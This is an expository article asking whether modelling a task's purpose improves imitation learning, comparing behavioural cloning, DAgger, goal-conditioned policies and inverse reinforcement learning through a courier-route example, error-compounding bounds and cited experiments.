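# Does modelling a task's purpose improve imitation learning?

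## Three ways to learn from an expert's example

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acquires a skill from recordings of an expert. The expert is usually a person, but Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, also count computer programs that are too slow to run in real time and whose decisions a faster learner can reproduce. Engineers use imitation when a task is easier to show than to specify. To write a numerical score for good driving, for example, they would have to decide exactly how much a pedestrian matters relative to a stop sign. Letting a robot learn by trial and error can also be costly or unsafe, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group the alignment of language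 models with robotic manipulation because in both, the right score is hard to write down and people can more easily produce examples of the behaviour they want.

A recording shows what the expert did but not what the expert was trying to achieve. A learner can copy the actions, or it can model the expert's purpose and act on that. Modelling the purpose requires more assumptions and usually a more complex method, but the hope is that the learner will need fewer examples and still succeed when circumstances change.

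### The courier and the closed road

Suppose a courier delivers to the same customer every morning. There are two roads from the depot, a flat one that is five kilometres long and a hilly one that is three kilometres long and climbs 120 metres. The courier takes the flat road on thirty recorded mornings. Then the council digs up the flat road, and a delivery robot trained on the recordings has to make the trip.

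Suppose the robot is a behavioural cloner, trained by ordinary supervised learning to predict the courier's action from the current situation. It has learned which way to go at each place, such as left at the fork outside the depot and straight on at the church. On the morning of the closure, it bears left as usual and arrives at a barrier. None of the thirty recordings contains a barrier, so whatever the robot does next is extrapolation, and there is no particular reason to expect it to turn round and try the hill.

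A reward learner instead learns a scoring rule that rates the courier's choices as good. Here, the rule can consist of a penalty for each kilometre and a penalty for each metre climbed. These penalties stay the same when the flat road closes, so the robot removes that road from its map, works out the best remaining route, and goes over the hill. It needs the corrected map, or some trial runs to discover the closure, because the scoring rule doesn't record which roads are open.

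With only two roads, the reward learner could hardly go wrong. If we add a third route, a flat canal path nine kilometres long, the thirty mornings of recordings don't show whether the courier would prefer it to the hill. The courier chose five flat kilometres over three kilometres with 120 metres of climbing, so the climb must count for more than two flat kilometres. The canal path is better than the hill only if the climb counts for more than six. The recordings fit a value of three as well as they fit ten. When choosing between the hill and the canal path, the robot may therefore pick a different one from the courier, even though its scoring rule fits the data perfectly.

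The third robot runs a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the destination as an extra input. Its designers label each recording with the place where the trip ended and train the robot to predict the courier's action from the current place and that label. This is still supervised prediction of actions. At the closure, the robot bears left at the fork when given the customer's address, because every trip to that address in its training data did. The label helps more if the recordings also cover other trips. If the courier sometimes delivered to a farm at the top of the hill, a dispatcher could send the robot to the farm first and then on to the customer. However, a person or planning program has to choose the farm as a stop, and the policy holds no separate record of how much the courier minds hills.

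*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli and colleagues, uses driving across a city to contrast copying an expert's turns with learning that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) had already built a learner of the second kind in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, using over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers. They had good reason not to assume that drivers simply want the fastest route, since in earlier research that they cite, only 35% of 2,517 routes driven by 102 people matched a commercial planner's fastest route. Their model assigns penalties to features of roads, such as road type, number of lanes and speed limit. In their words, it captures "the reasons for actions rather than the actions themselves". If a road becomes congested, its penalty rises and the alternatives become more probable, while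 every other road's penalty stays the same.

They also argued that modelling costs takes less data than predicting turns directly. A driver's next turn depends on the state of every road further along, so a model that predicts turns from the destination and the state of those roads has an enormous number of combinations to learn. A model of costs only has to learn how each road's features relate to its own cost. This does reduce the data needed if drivers roughly minimise the sum of these costs. The reduction would be smaller if, say, the cost of a bridge depended on which road the driver had taken to reach it.

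The taxi model combines two ideas from the courier scene by keeping the destination separate from the costs. A high cost learned for hills therefore applies to trips to any address.

### The working vocabulary

The formal setting for all of this is the Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. A state, written *s*, is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which in this case is where the robot is and which roads are open. An action, written *a*, is what the robot does in that state. The dynamics are how the environment responds, expressed as the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Bearing left at the fork is an action. The fact that it leads onto the flat road is part of the dynamics, and the council's digging changed that.

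A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. Researchers write it π(*a* | *s*), the probability of action *a* in state *s*. A reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) gives a score to each state and action, and the reward learner assumes that the expert was trying to make the total over time large. The horizon *T* is the number of steps over which the scores add up:

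$$r(s_1,a_1) + r(s_2,a_2) + \dots + r(s_T,a_T).$$

Some researchers instead use an endless horizon and multiply each reward by a constant factor slightly below one for every time step of delay, so that rewards in the distant future count for little. The courier's penalties are negative rewards.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states together with the expert's actions in them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call a recording of states alone an observation, not a demonstration. A video of the courier's van is an observation, and adding a log of the steering wheel and pedals makes it a demonstration. A behavioural cloner needs demonstrations because it learns by predicting the expert's actions.

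Cloning learns a policy directly from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning, the technical name for what the reward learner does, uses demonstrations to infer a reward function and then has to find a policy that earns high reward. A goal-conditioned policy is a rule π(*a* | *s*, *g*), where *g* is the goal. The goal can be a target state, such as the courier's address, or an instruction in words.

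### Four costs that go by the name of efficiency

Claims that one method is more "efficient" than another are easy to misread, because methods use different resources. The sense of sample efficiency that matters most for imitation is how few demonstrations a learner needs to reach a given performance. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour count complete expert trajectories, because they regard these as the data that is hard to obtain. However, this count ignores the length of each trajectory. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, ran experiments with a single trajectory and varied its length from 50 to 500 steps, so their smallest and largest datasets would have the same trajectory count.

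The number of trials a method needs in the environment is separate from the number of demonstrations it needs. A cloner can train on a fixed set of recordings without acting at all. A reward learner has to find out what its candidate rewards would lead to, and without a usable model of the dynamics it must act and observe the results, sometimes over thousands or millions of steps. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, often use "sample efficiency" to mean needing few of these trials. A method that needs few demonstrations but many trials can therefore be correctly called sample-efficient in one paper and sample-inefficient in another.

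With a good simulator or an accurate map, a learner can replace trials with computation. Inverse reinforcement learning typically alternates between adjusting the reward and improving a policy for it until both settle, which may require solving a planning problem repeatedly. Piot and colleagues picked two methods that avoid this loop so that errors in repeated planning would not affect their comparison. Both methods still had to solve one planning problem at the end to turn the reward into a policy, and the experimenters supplied the complete dynamics for that step, which the cloner did not need.

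The last requirement to compare is data other than expert demonstrations. One of those two methods also needed trajectories from a non-expert policy, and received 50 short runs of random behaviour. Other learners use observations without actions, or demonstrations of neighbouring tasks. Such data may be easy to collect, but a comparison that counts only expert demonstrations will favour the learner that received it. Prior knowledge can skew a comparison in a similar way. If someone specifies distance and climb as the two features for the courier's reward learner to score, that person has already done a fair part of the inference, while a cloner given raw positions has had no such help.

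### Four ways for conditions to change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of the demonstrations and those in which the learner acts. Researchers have often tested imitation learners in the same environment that produced the demonstrations, where a robot that memorised the courier's turns can do as well as one that learned the courier's purpose. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) criticised this practice in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* and built an alternative, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace. All demonstrations of a task start from one fixed arrangement, and the tests then change one aspect of the world at a time. The standard algorithms the team tried overfitted heavily to the original arrangement.

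The mildest change is a new starting state. The courier's robot sets out from a different depot, but the town otherwise works as before. In the block-pushing tasks, these changes range from moving every object by up to 5% of its possible range to placing everything at random. The 5% change defeats only a learner that has more or less memorised a sequence of movements. New colours, new shapes and a different number of blocks also formally count as new starting states, because the state includes the objects, but in practice they test whether the learner has worked out which properties of the blocks matter to the task.

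Changed dynamics are different because the same action in the same place now has another result. Toyer and colleagues vary friction and motor strength without showing the robot the new values. Other researchers have trained a learner on demonstrations from a simulated four-legged creature and then disabled two of the creature's legs. The road closure is a fairly harsh change of this type. Piot and colleagues changed how likely each next state was in their experiments, but never which next states were possible. A closed road removes a possible next state, so results from their gentler disturbance do not necessarily extend to it.

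When the customer moves but the town stays the same, only the goal changes. A goal-conditioned policy is designed for this, at least when the new destination is not too different from those in its training data. A reward learner may do badly, even if it coped with the closure, if its reward includes a bonus for reaching the old address, because it will still plan a route there. Whether a reward transfers therefore depends on what changed and on what its designers included in it.

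The learner itself causes the last kind of shift. The town is the same, but the robot takes one corner slightly wide and ends up on a verge where the courier never drove. It has no example to follow there, so it is more likely to err again, and small mistakes can compound. This shift can occur in any deployment, even one that otherwise matches the demonstrations.

### Ng and Russell's hypothesis

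The case for modelling purpose goes back to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which set out the problem of extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell were motivated by the view that the reward function, rather than the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable ..." of a task (quoted by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

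A shorter description of the expert's behaviour should take fewer demonstrations to learn. In a town with two hundred junctions, a policy needs an entry for each junction, and a new set of entries for each destination, whereas the courier's reward consists of two penalties. But those penalties reproduce the courier's turns only when combined with a planner and the dynamics, which here include the map. A robot that has to learn the dynamics from scratch needs trials in place of the demonstrations it saves. Rewards are also not always shorter than policies. If the courier only followed the blue signs, the policy fits in one line, and a reward that reproduced it would be no simpler because it would have to score following blue signs.

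Transferability matters when conditions change, chiefly when the dynamics change. A policy depends on the old dynamics, since "bear left" was good advice only while the left fork led somewhere. A reward can in principle stay the same when the road network changes. But the learner has to find the right reward, which Ng and Russell treated as a key issue because many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including the one that scores everything zero and so makes every policy optimal. For this reason, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could safely train another car in another city. The canal path poses the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

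The hypothesis also assumes that a reward function can express the task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the courier is told never to return by the road used on the way out. A reward based only on the current position and turn cannot enforce this unless the designers add a memory of the outward trip to the state.

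In the subtitle of a 2013 paper, Piot and colleagues asked whether a reward function is worth estimating, a natural question that they noted the literature had not really addressed. They observed that a cloned policy is ready to use as soon as training ends, while a reward still leaves a planning problem to solve. But the cloned policy is fixed and cannot adapt if the dynamics change. Their partial answer was that the value of estimating a reward depends heavily on what kind of reward the expert is pursuing.

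## Behavioural cloning: copying the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, so a method that models purpose has to outperform it to justify the added complexity. The best-known theoretical criticism of cloning is that small mistakes compound over a long task. Work since 2024 has shown that this problem is less severe than the criticism suggests in some settings and more severe in others.

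### The objective and the training loop

A cloner starts with *n* demonstrations, each *T* steps long, and a policy class Π, which is the set of policies it can choose from. In practice, Π is usually every possible setting of the weights in one neural network. The cloner picks the policy that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i).$$

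The log loss on a single step is −log π(*a* | *s*). If the policy gave "bear left" a probability of 0.9 and the courier did bear left, the loss is about 0.1. If the policy gave it a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, so log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

During training, the network takes a batch of recorded states and outputs a probability for every action. An optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly to make the recorded actions more probable. This repeats until the loss stops falling on a held-out set of demonstrations. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, engineers often have the network output a single number and train it to minimise the squared difference from the expert's number. This is equivalent to making the recorded actions more probable if the errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.

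Language models are first trained in the same way. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the dynamics append that token to the text. Results about how errors build up in cloning therefore apply to generated text as well as to robots.

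### How a small error rate can cost *T*²

A cloner's mistakes can take it to states that the expert never visited. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that its loss can therefore grow with the square of the horizon.

To see why, suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε<sub>t</sub> be the probability that the cloner disagrees with the expert at step *t*, measured in the states that the expert visits, and let ε be the average of these probabilities over the *T* steps. Until the cloner makes its first mistake, it is in the same states as the expert. The probability that the first mistake comes at step *t* is therefore at most ε<sub>t</sub>. After that, the cloner may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at this step and every later one, which is *T* − *t* + 1 steps in all. Adding up over the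 possible times of the first mistake gives

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon .$$

One factor of *T* comes from the number of steps at which a mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps over which a mistake can keep hurting performance.

Suppose the courier's robot makes an error once in a thousand steps, and that an error puts it on a verge from which it never returns. It spends an average of 4.9 steps on the verge on a trip of 100 steps, and 18.8 on a trip of 200, so doubling the distance nearly quadruples the average time spent there. If the robot could get back onto the road after a single bad step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

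Quadratic growth can occur in practice as well as in the bound. In 2006, Kääriäinen had already given an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes in a sequence-prediction problem where one error makes every later output wrong until a second error reverses it. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps and 17.7 over 200. But these are worst cases, and in many tasks an error does less damage.

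### DAgger: asking the expert for corrections

When the expert has never visited the verge, one remedy is to ask the expert what to do there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger first trains a cloner on ordinary demonstrations. The cloner then acts in the environment, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labelled states to the earlier data, trains a new cloner on all of it, and repeats the process.

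The error rate now refers to states that the learner itself visits. Let *u* be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost over the whole task is then at most *uT*ε. When the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon. When a mistake is irreversible, such as driving a robot off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than before.

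Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A human expert supplied the steering, and each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. Ordinary behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were very similar and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program with access to the game's internal state, always jumped from some distance away, so the demonstrations didn't cover what to do when pressed against one. The Mario trained with DAgger travelled about 3,000 units on average through stages roughly 4,250 units long.

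Cloning did much better when its predictions had less influence on its later inputs. In a handwriting test, the learner used its guess for each character to help identify the next. Accuracy was 82% when each character was identified independently, 83.6% with cloning, and 85.5% with DAgger.

DAgger keeps behavioural cloning's supervised objective and changes only where the training states come from, so its success is evidence against training only on states the expert visited, more than against copying the expert's actions. It requires more of the expert's time, because an expert has to label the states the learner reaches. This can be difficult when those states are dangerous, such as when a car is about to leave the road.

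### When the horizon drops out

The bound of *T*²ε takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked instead how well a cloner does after training on *n* complete demonstrations with the log loss. Their answer, as Rohatgi and colleagues restate it, is that the policy's distribution over whole trajectories gets close to the expert's at a rate that doesn't depend on the horizon. With probability at least 1 − δ,

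$$D_H^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*) \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here π\* is the expert's policy, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and *D*<sub>H</sub> is the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Real policy classes are infinite, but the same argument works with a suitable measure of their complexity in place of |Π|.

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. Taking logs turns this product into one sum over actions and another over next states. The second sum is the same for every policy, so it does not affect the choice of policy. A cloner that minimises the total log loss over actions therefore chooses the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most probable, even though it never models the dynamics.

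Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and let *p* be the probability that the cloned policy would copy the expert at every step of a demonstration. The log losses along that demonstration add up to −log *p*. The policy deviates somewhere with probability 1 − *p*, which is never more than −log *p*. So if the total log loss per demonstration averages 0.03 on fresh data, at most 3% of runs depart from the expert at all, whether the task has a hundred steps or ten thousand.

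Suppose the cloner chooses among a million policies using 1,000 demonstrations, and we want the guarantee to hold with 95% probability. The bound on the squared distance is then 0.034. If the task's maximum total score is one point, the cloner loses at most 0.034 points relative to a deterministic expert. If the expert sometimes randomises, the basic guarantee uses the distance rather than its square, which allows a loss of up to 0.18 points.

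The result depends on several assumptions:

- The policy class contains the expert's policy.
- The total reward for the task stays within a fixed range, however long the task is.
- The policy class doesn't become more complex as the horizon grows. One network that acts at every step satisfies this.
- The demonstrations are independent, and the learner acts in the environment that produced them.

The older analysis is correct, but it doesn't account for longer demonstrations containing more examples. If one network acts at every step, doubling the length of each demonstration gives it twice as many decisions to learn from, which halves the upper bound on its error rate per step. This cancels one factor of *T*. The other factor disappears only because the total reward is fixed. If every step can earn or lose a point, more reward can be lost in a longer task, and the bound on the loss grows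 in proportion to *T*. If the designers also train a separate policy for each step, the complexity of the policy class grows with *T* too, and the bound again grows with *T*².

When a task is judged only by whether it was completed, such as proving a theorem or delivering a parcel, its length alone is therefore no reason to expect cloning to fail. This conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions about the policy class and the kind of action, and other theorists have since tested both.

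### When actions are continuous

Under the guarantee, a prediction counts as a copy only if it matches the expert's action exactly. That makes sense for a chess move or a word, but a policy that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner estimates a smooth function from *n* noiseless samples. Its typical error can fall to about 1/*n*, while the probability that it misses the exact value stays at 1. The guarantee therefore doesn't show what happens when a policy makes many tiny errors.

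They prove that these errors can grow exponentially, even in systems that look easy to control. In their examples, disturbances die out both with no control input and under the expert's control. Yet for any learner that returns a smooth, deterministic policy, there is a case where running the policy for *T* steps gives an error of at least a constant times 1.05<sup>*T*</sup> times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05<sup>*T*</sup> is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. Adding the same amount of random noise in every state doesn't help.

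The proof uses two environments, each with its own expert. Neither expert strays in the direction in which the environments differ, so their demonstrations are identical in the region that matters. A response that reduces a disturbance in one environment amplifies it in the other. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both, but would not reproduce the experts' behaviour.

The same difficulty appears in a simpler, one-dimensional example, though here, unlike in the main result, the system is unstable to begin with. A robot is a small distance *x* off course, and one step later it will be at either 1.1*x* or −1.1*x*, plus whatever correction it makes. The robot has no information about which sign applies. Near the centre, any smooth policy makes a correction roughly proportional to *x*, say *kx*. The distance then grows by a factor of either |1.1 + *k*| or |−1.1 + *k*| per step, and whatever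 *k* is, one of these is at least 1.1. With the sign that gives the larger factor, a deviation of one millimetre grows to at least 117 millimetres after 50 steps.

This result applies to cloning and any other method that learns only from the demonstrations and returns such a policy, including inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction. The learner lacks knowledge of the dynamics, which would let it restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. A reward learner that practises in a simulator can avoid the problem, but the simulator contributes at least as much to that as the reward does.

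Some methods that don't need a simulator can also limit the growth of errors. In action chunking, the policy commits to several actions in a row before looking at the state again, which gives the system's own stability time to damp the error. A diffusion policy generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so its randomness can vary from state to state. Simchowitz and colleagues tested both on the difficult system from their proof. Ordinary cloning performed worse in use as its loss on held-out data fell, and random control inputs eventually did better than every learned policy. Diffusion did better than ordinary cloning, and adding action chunks removed the exponential growth in error.

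More varied data can also help. If the expert's trajectories are spread out enough around the usual route, and the expert is smooth and keeps the system stable, the error bound for plain cloning grows only in proportion to the horizon. The courier's thirty mornings would be more useful if the van had wandered a little within its lane. However, when the system is unstable without constant control and has enough dimensions, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid error that grows exponentially with the horizon in the worst case.

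### When the policy class leaves out the expert

Foster, Block and Misra assumed that some policy in the class matches the expert exactly. That assumption fails when the expert remembers something the policy can't see, or when a small language model imitates a larger one. This mismatch is called misspecification, and Rohatgi and colleagues worked out how much damage it does.

They found that even with unlimited data, log-loss cloning can pick a policy whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is about *T* times that of the best policy in the class. If the best available policy has a squared distance of 0.0001 and the task takes 1,000 steps, cloning may pick one at around 0.1 because its log loss is lower.

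They then showed that a better objective would fix this if computation were not a constraint. A method that compares pairs of policies by the probabilities they give to whole trajectories gets within a constant factor of the best policy, using the same demonstrations and no trials in the environment. However, it has to solve a nested optimisation problem that is impractical for large policy classes. They also proved that any objective that adds up separate losses for each step can do worse than the best policy by a factor proportional to *T*, which rules out most simple repairs. For one basic family of sequence models, a standard cryptographic assumption implies that no efficient algorithm can do dramatically better, although extra computation can bring a modest improvement.

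Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the lower bound for step-by-step objectives. In the example behind it, the best policy's squared distance from the expert is only 2<sup>−*T*</sup>, which is negligible for any long task even after multiplying by *T*. Their separate result for the ordinary log loss doesn't rely on such a tiny mismatch and is more worrying in practice. It gives engineers a reason to use a larger network or supply missing inputs before concluding that copying actions has failed.

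### Causal confusion

Giving a cloner more inputs can also make it worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A cloner that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, since a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. But when the cloner drives, it brakes only if the light is already on, so it never starts braking. With the dashboard covered, the same network has to predict braking from its causes, such as a pedestrian in the road.

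They ran a controlled test of this problem on five standard tasks: MountainCar (a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the confounded version of each task, the cloner's input included the previous action, either as an extra number in the state or as a symbol drawn on the screen. In the original version, random noise replaced the extra number, or the screen had no symbol. The networks and demonstrations were the same in both versions, and every policy reached almost zero error on held-out expert data.

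With the original inputs, the cloned policy's performance approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. When the inputs also included the previous action, the policy either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the previous action as an input had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but played worse.

The experimenters planted the misleading cue in these tasks, so the tests show that the problem can occur but not how common it is. For evidence from a more natural setting, de Haan and colleagues cited an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two versions of a policy received an overhead view of the road, and one also received the car's recent positions.

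| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the expert's actions better than the policy without it, but drove a little over half as far. It did worse on all three driving measures, though the error margins for interventions and collisions overlap.

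*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies this form of the mistake, in which a policy that sees past observations learns to repeat its previous action. Suppose a driver changes action only twice in 100 steps, once to pull away and once to brake. A policy that always repeats the previous action is right 98% of the time, but it never leaves the kerb. The Ross and Bagnell bound allows for this failure, since 100² × 0.02 is 200, more than the maximum possible loss over the whole trip.

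The problem does show up in the log loss when it is summed over the whole trip. If the policy gives a 98% probability to repeating the last action and 2% to changing it, its log loss averages only 0.1 per step but adds up to 9.8 over the trip. A useful guarantee needs a total well below 1. With enough demonstrations and a suitable policy class, the cloner should learn from the rare moments when the driver first brakes and the light is still off. This fits the tasks in which the confounded cloner eventually caught up. More data does not always help, though. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a component that can reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying its input. The shortcut then solves the training problem perfectly, so no quantity of demonstrations will remove it.

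De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to test which inputs matter. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, try different subsets in the environment, and favour those that earn more reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, this closed most of the gap within tens of episodes. For comparison, they ran generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until its behaviour in the environment resembles the demonstrations. It needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper and never got above chance on the Atari games. The comparison somewhat favours their method, which received a score for each episode that an imitation learner often doesn't have.

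In a second version of the remedy, the learner asks the expert about states on which the candidate policies disagree. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds to reach a similar reward on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. But asking the expert did not work on the Atari games, probably because agreement with the expert predicts reward imperfectly.

Researchers still disagree about how to classify these failures, and some attribute them to the learner's own actions changing which states it encounters. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reports that the problem persists in recent robot models, some of which tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. So far, each case has needed its own fix, unless engineers can query the expert repeatedly, as DAgger requires.

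### What to hold against cloning

Comparing a method with a weak behavioural cloner makes the method look better than it is. A fair test would use the log loss for discrete actions and try action chunks or a diffusion policy for continuous ones. The cloner's network should be large enough to represent the expert, and the experimenters should check whether the cloner drives better without history. They should also judge the cloner by how it acts in the environment, because lower loss on held-out demonstrations went with worse behaviour in Pong, in the driving experiment and in the continuous-control experiment, even though the system in the last of these was stable.

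A reward learner with a simulator may outperform cloning because it can practise, rather than because it models the task's purpose. A comparison with DAgger, which also lets the learner practise, would help to separate these explanations, although expert corrections and unsupervised trials require different resources. If the recordings mix trips to different customers and omit the address, the resulting errors come from the missing address rather than from cloning itself, because a cloner can't condition on a goal it wasn't given.

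Behavioural cloning doesn't weigh departures from the expert by how much they matter. Its objective penalises a needless lane change and a failure to stop at a crossing equally if the policy gave the expert's action the same probability in both cases. When the network can't copy everything, or there is too little data to learn everything, a score for outcomes could help training prioritise the errors with the worst consequences.

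The guarantees for behavioural cloning also assume that the learner acts in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, so they don't cover changes to that environment, such as the flat road closing.

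## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring what the expert wants

A penalty for each kilometre and each climb still applies after the flat road closes, but the courier's recordings contain only positions and turns, so a learner has to infer the penalties from the courier's behaviour. According to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Rudolf Kálmán posed this kind of problem in 1964 as "inverse optimal control", decades before Ng and Russell took it up.

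### Guess a reward, plan, compare, adjust

Nearly all the methods run the same loop. The learner proposes a reward and finds the behaviour that this reward favours. It compares that behaviour with the demonstrations, then adjusts the reward so that the demonstrations score better relative to its own behaviour. It repeats this until its behaviour is close enough to the demonstrations.

An early version with guarantees came from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each state by a list of numbers called features, φ(*s*), such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit another car. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, *r*(*s*) = *w* · φ(*s*), with unknown weights *w*. The feature expectations of a policy are the feature totals it accumulates on average, with a discount factor γ that makes later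 steps count for less:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\phi(s_t)\Big].$$

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the policy's expected total reward is *w* · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected total reward, whatever the weights are. If the robot's trips involve as much distance and climbing as the courier's, the robot does as well as the courier by the courier's standards, even if nobody knows how much the courier minds hills. If the feature expectations differ by at most ε and the weight vector has a length of at most 1, the expected total rewards also differ by at most ε.

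The algorithm looks for such a match as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

The result is a collection of policies, and perhaps none of them matches the expert on its own. A designer can inspect them and pick one, or the robot can draw one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities chosen to bring the average features close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop stops after a limited number of rounds and that the mixture performs almost as well as the expert. They didn't prove that the final weights match the expert's, but the guarantee holds even if they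 don't.

They tested the method on a simulated highway, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style the driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and in the "nasty" style the driver hit as many cars as possible. The nasty demonstrator was in collision 11.7% of the time, and the learned driver 13.3%. As expected, the inferred weight on collisions was negative for the nice style (−0.077) and positive for the nasty one (0.234). For a style in which the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, the weight was 0.009, a very slight preference for collisions that the driver had not intended to show. These results somewhat overstate the algorithm's performance, because a person looked at the policies from 30 rounds and chose the best one.

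Matching features works less well for learning the reward itself when the expert is inconsistent. Suppose that in a smaller town the flat road is 2 km long and the hilly road 1 km, and the courier takes the flat road on three mornings in four. A planner that always picks the best route will take the same road every morning, unless the weights make the two roads exactly equal. The robot can still reproduce the courier's preference for the flat road by mixing the two policies three to one. But both roads are optimal only under a reward that scores them equally, and that reward doesn't capture the preference, since it would fit a courier who took the hilly road nine times in ten equally well.

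### The maximum-entropy formula

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by assuming that the expert usually, but not always, picks routes with higher reward. Write τ for a route and *f*(τ) for its total features. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a route is

$$P(\tau\mid w)=\frac{\exp\big(w\cdot f(\tau)\big)}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'}\exp\big(w\cdot f(\tau')\big).$$

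Here *Z* is the sum of the same quantity over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's odds by about 2.72.

The name comes from the justification for the formula. Many distributions over routes have the same average features as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as uncertain as possible in every other respect, so that it doesn't add preferences the features don't support. That distribution has the exponential form above, and the weights that produce it are also the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. To find them, the learner repeatedly moves the weights in the direction

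$$\bar f_{\text{demonstrated}}-\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid w)\,f(\tau),$$

which is the average features in the demonstrations minus the average that the current weights predict. If the predicted trips involve more climbing than the courier's, the learner makes climbing more expensive. With certain outcomes there are no false peaks, so small adjustments eventually reach the best fit.

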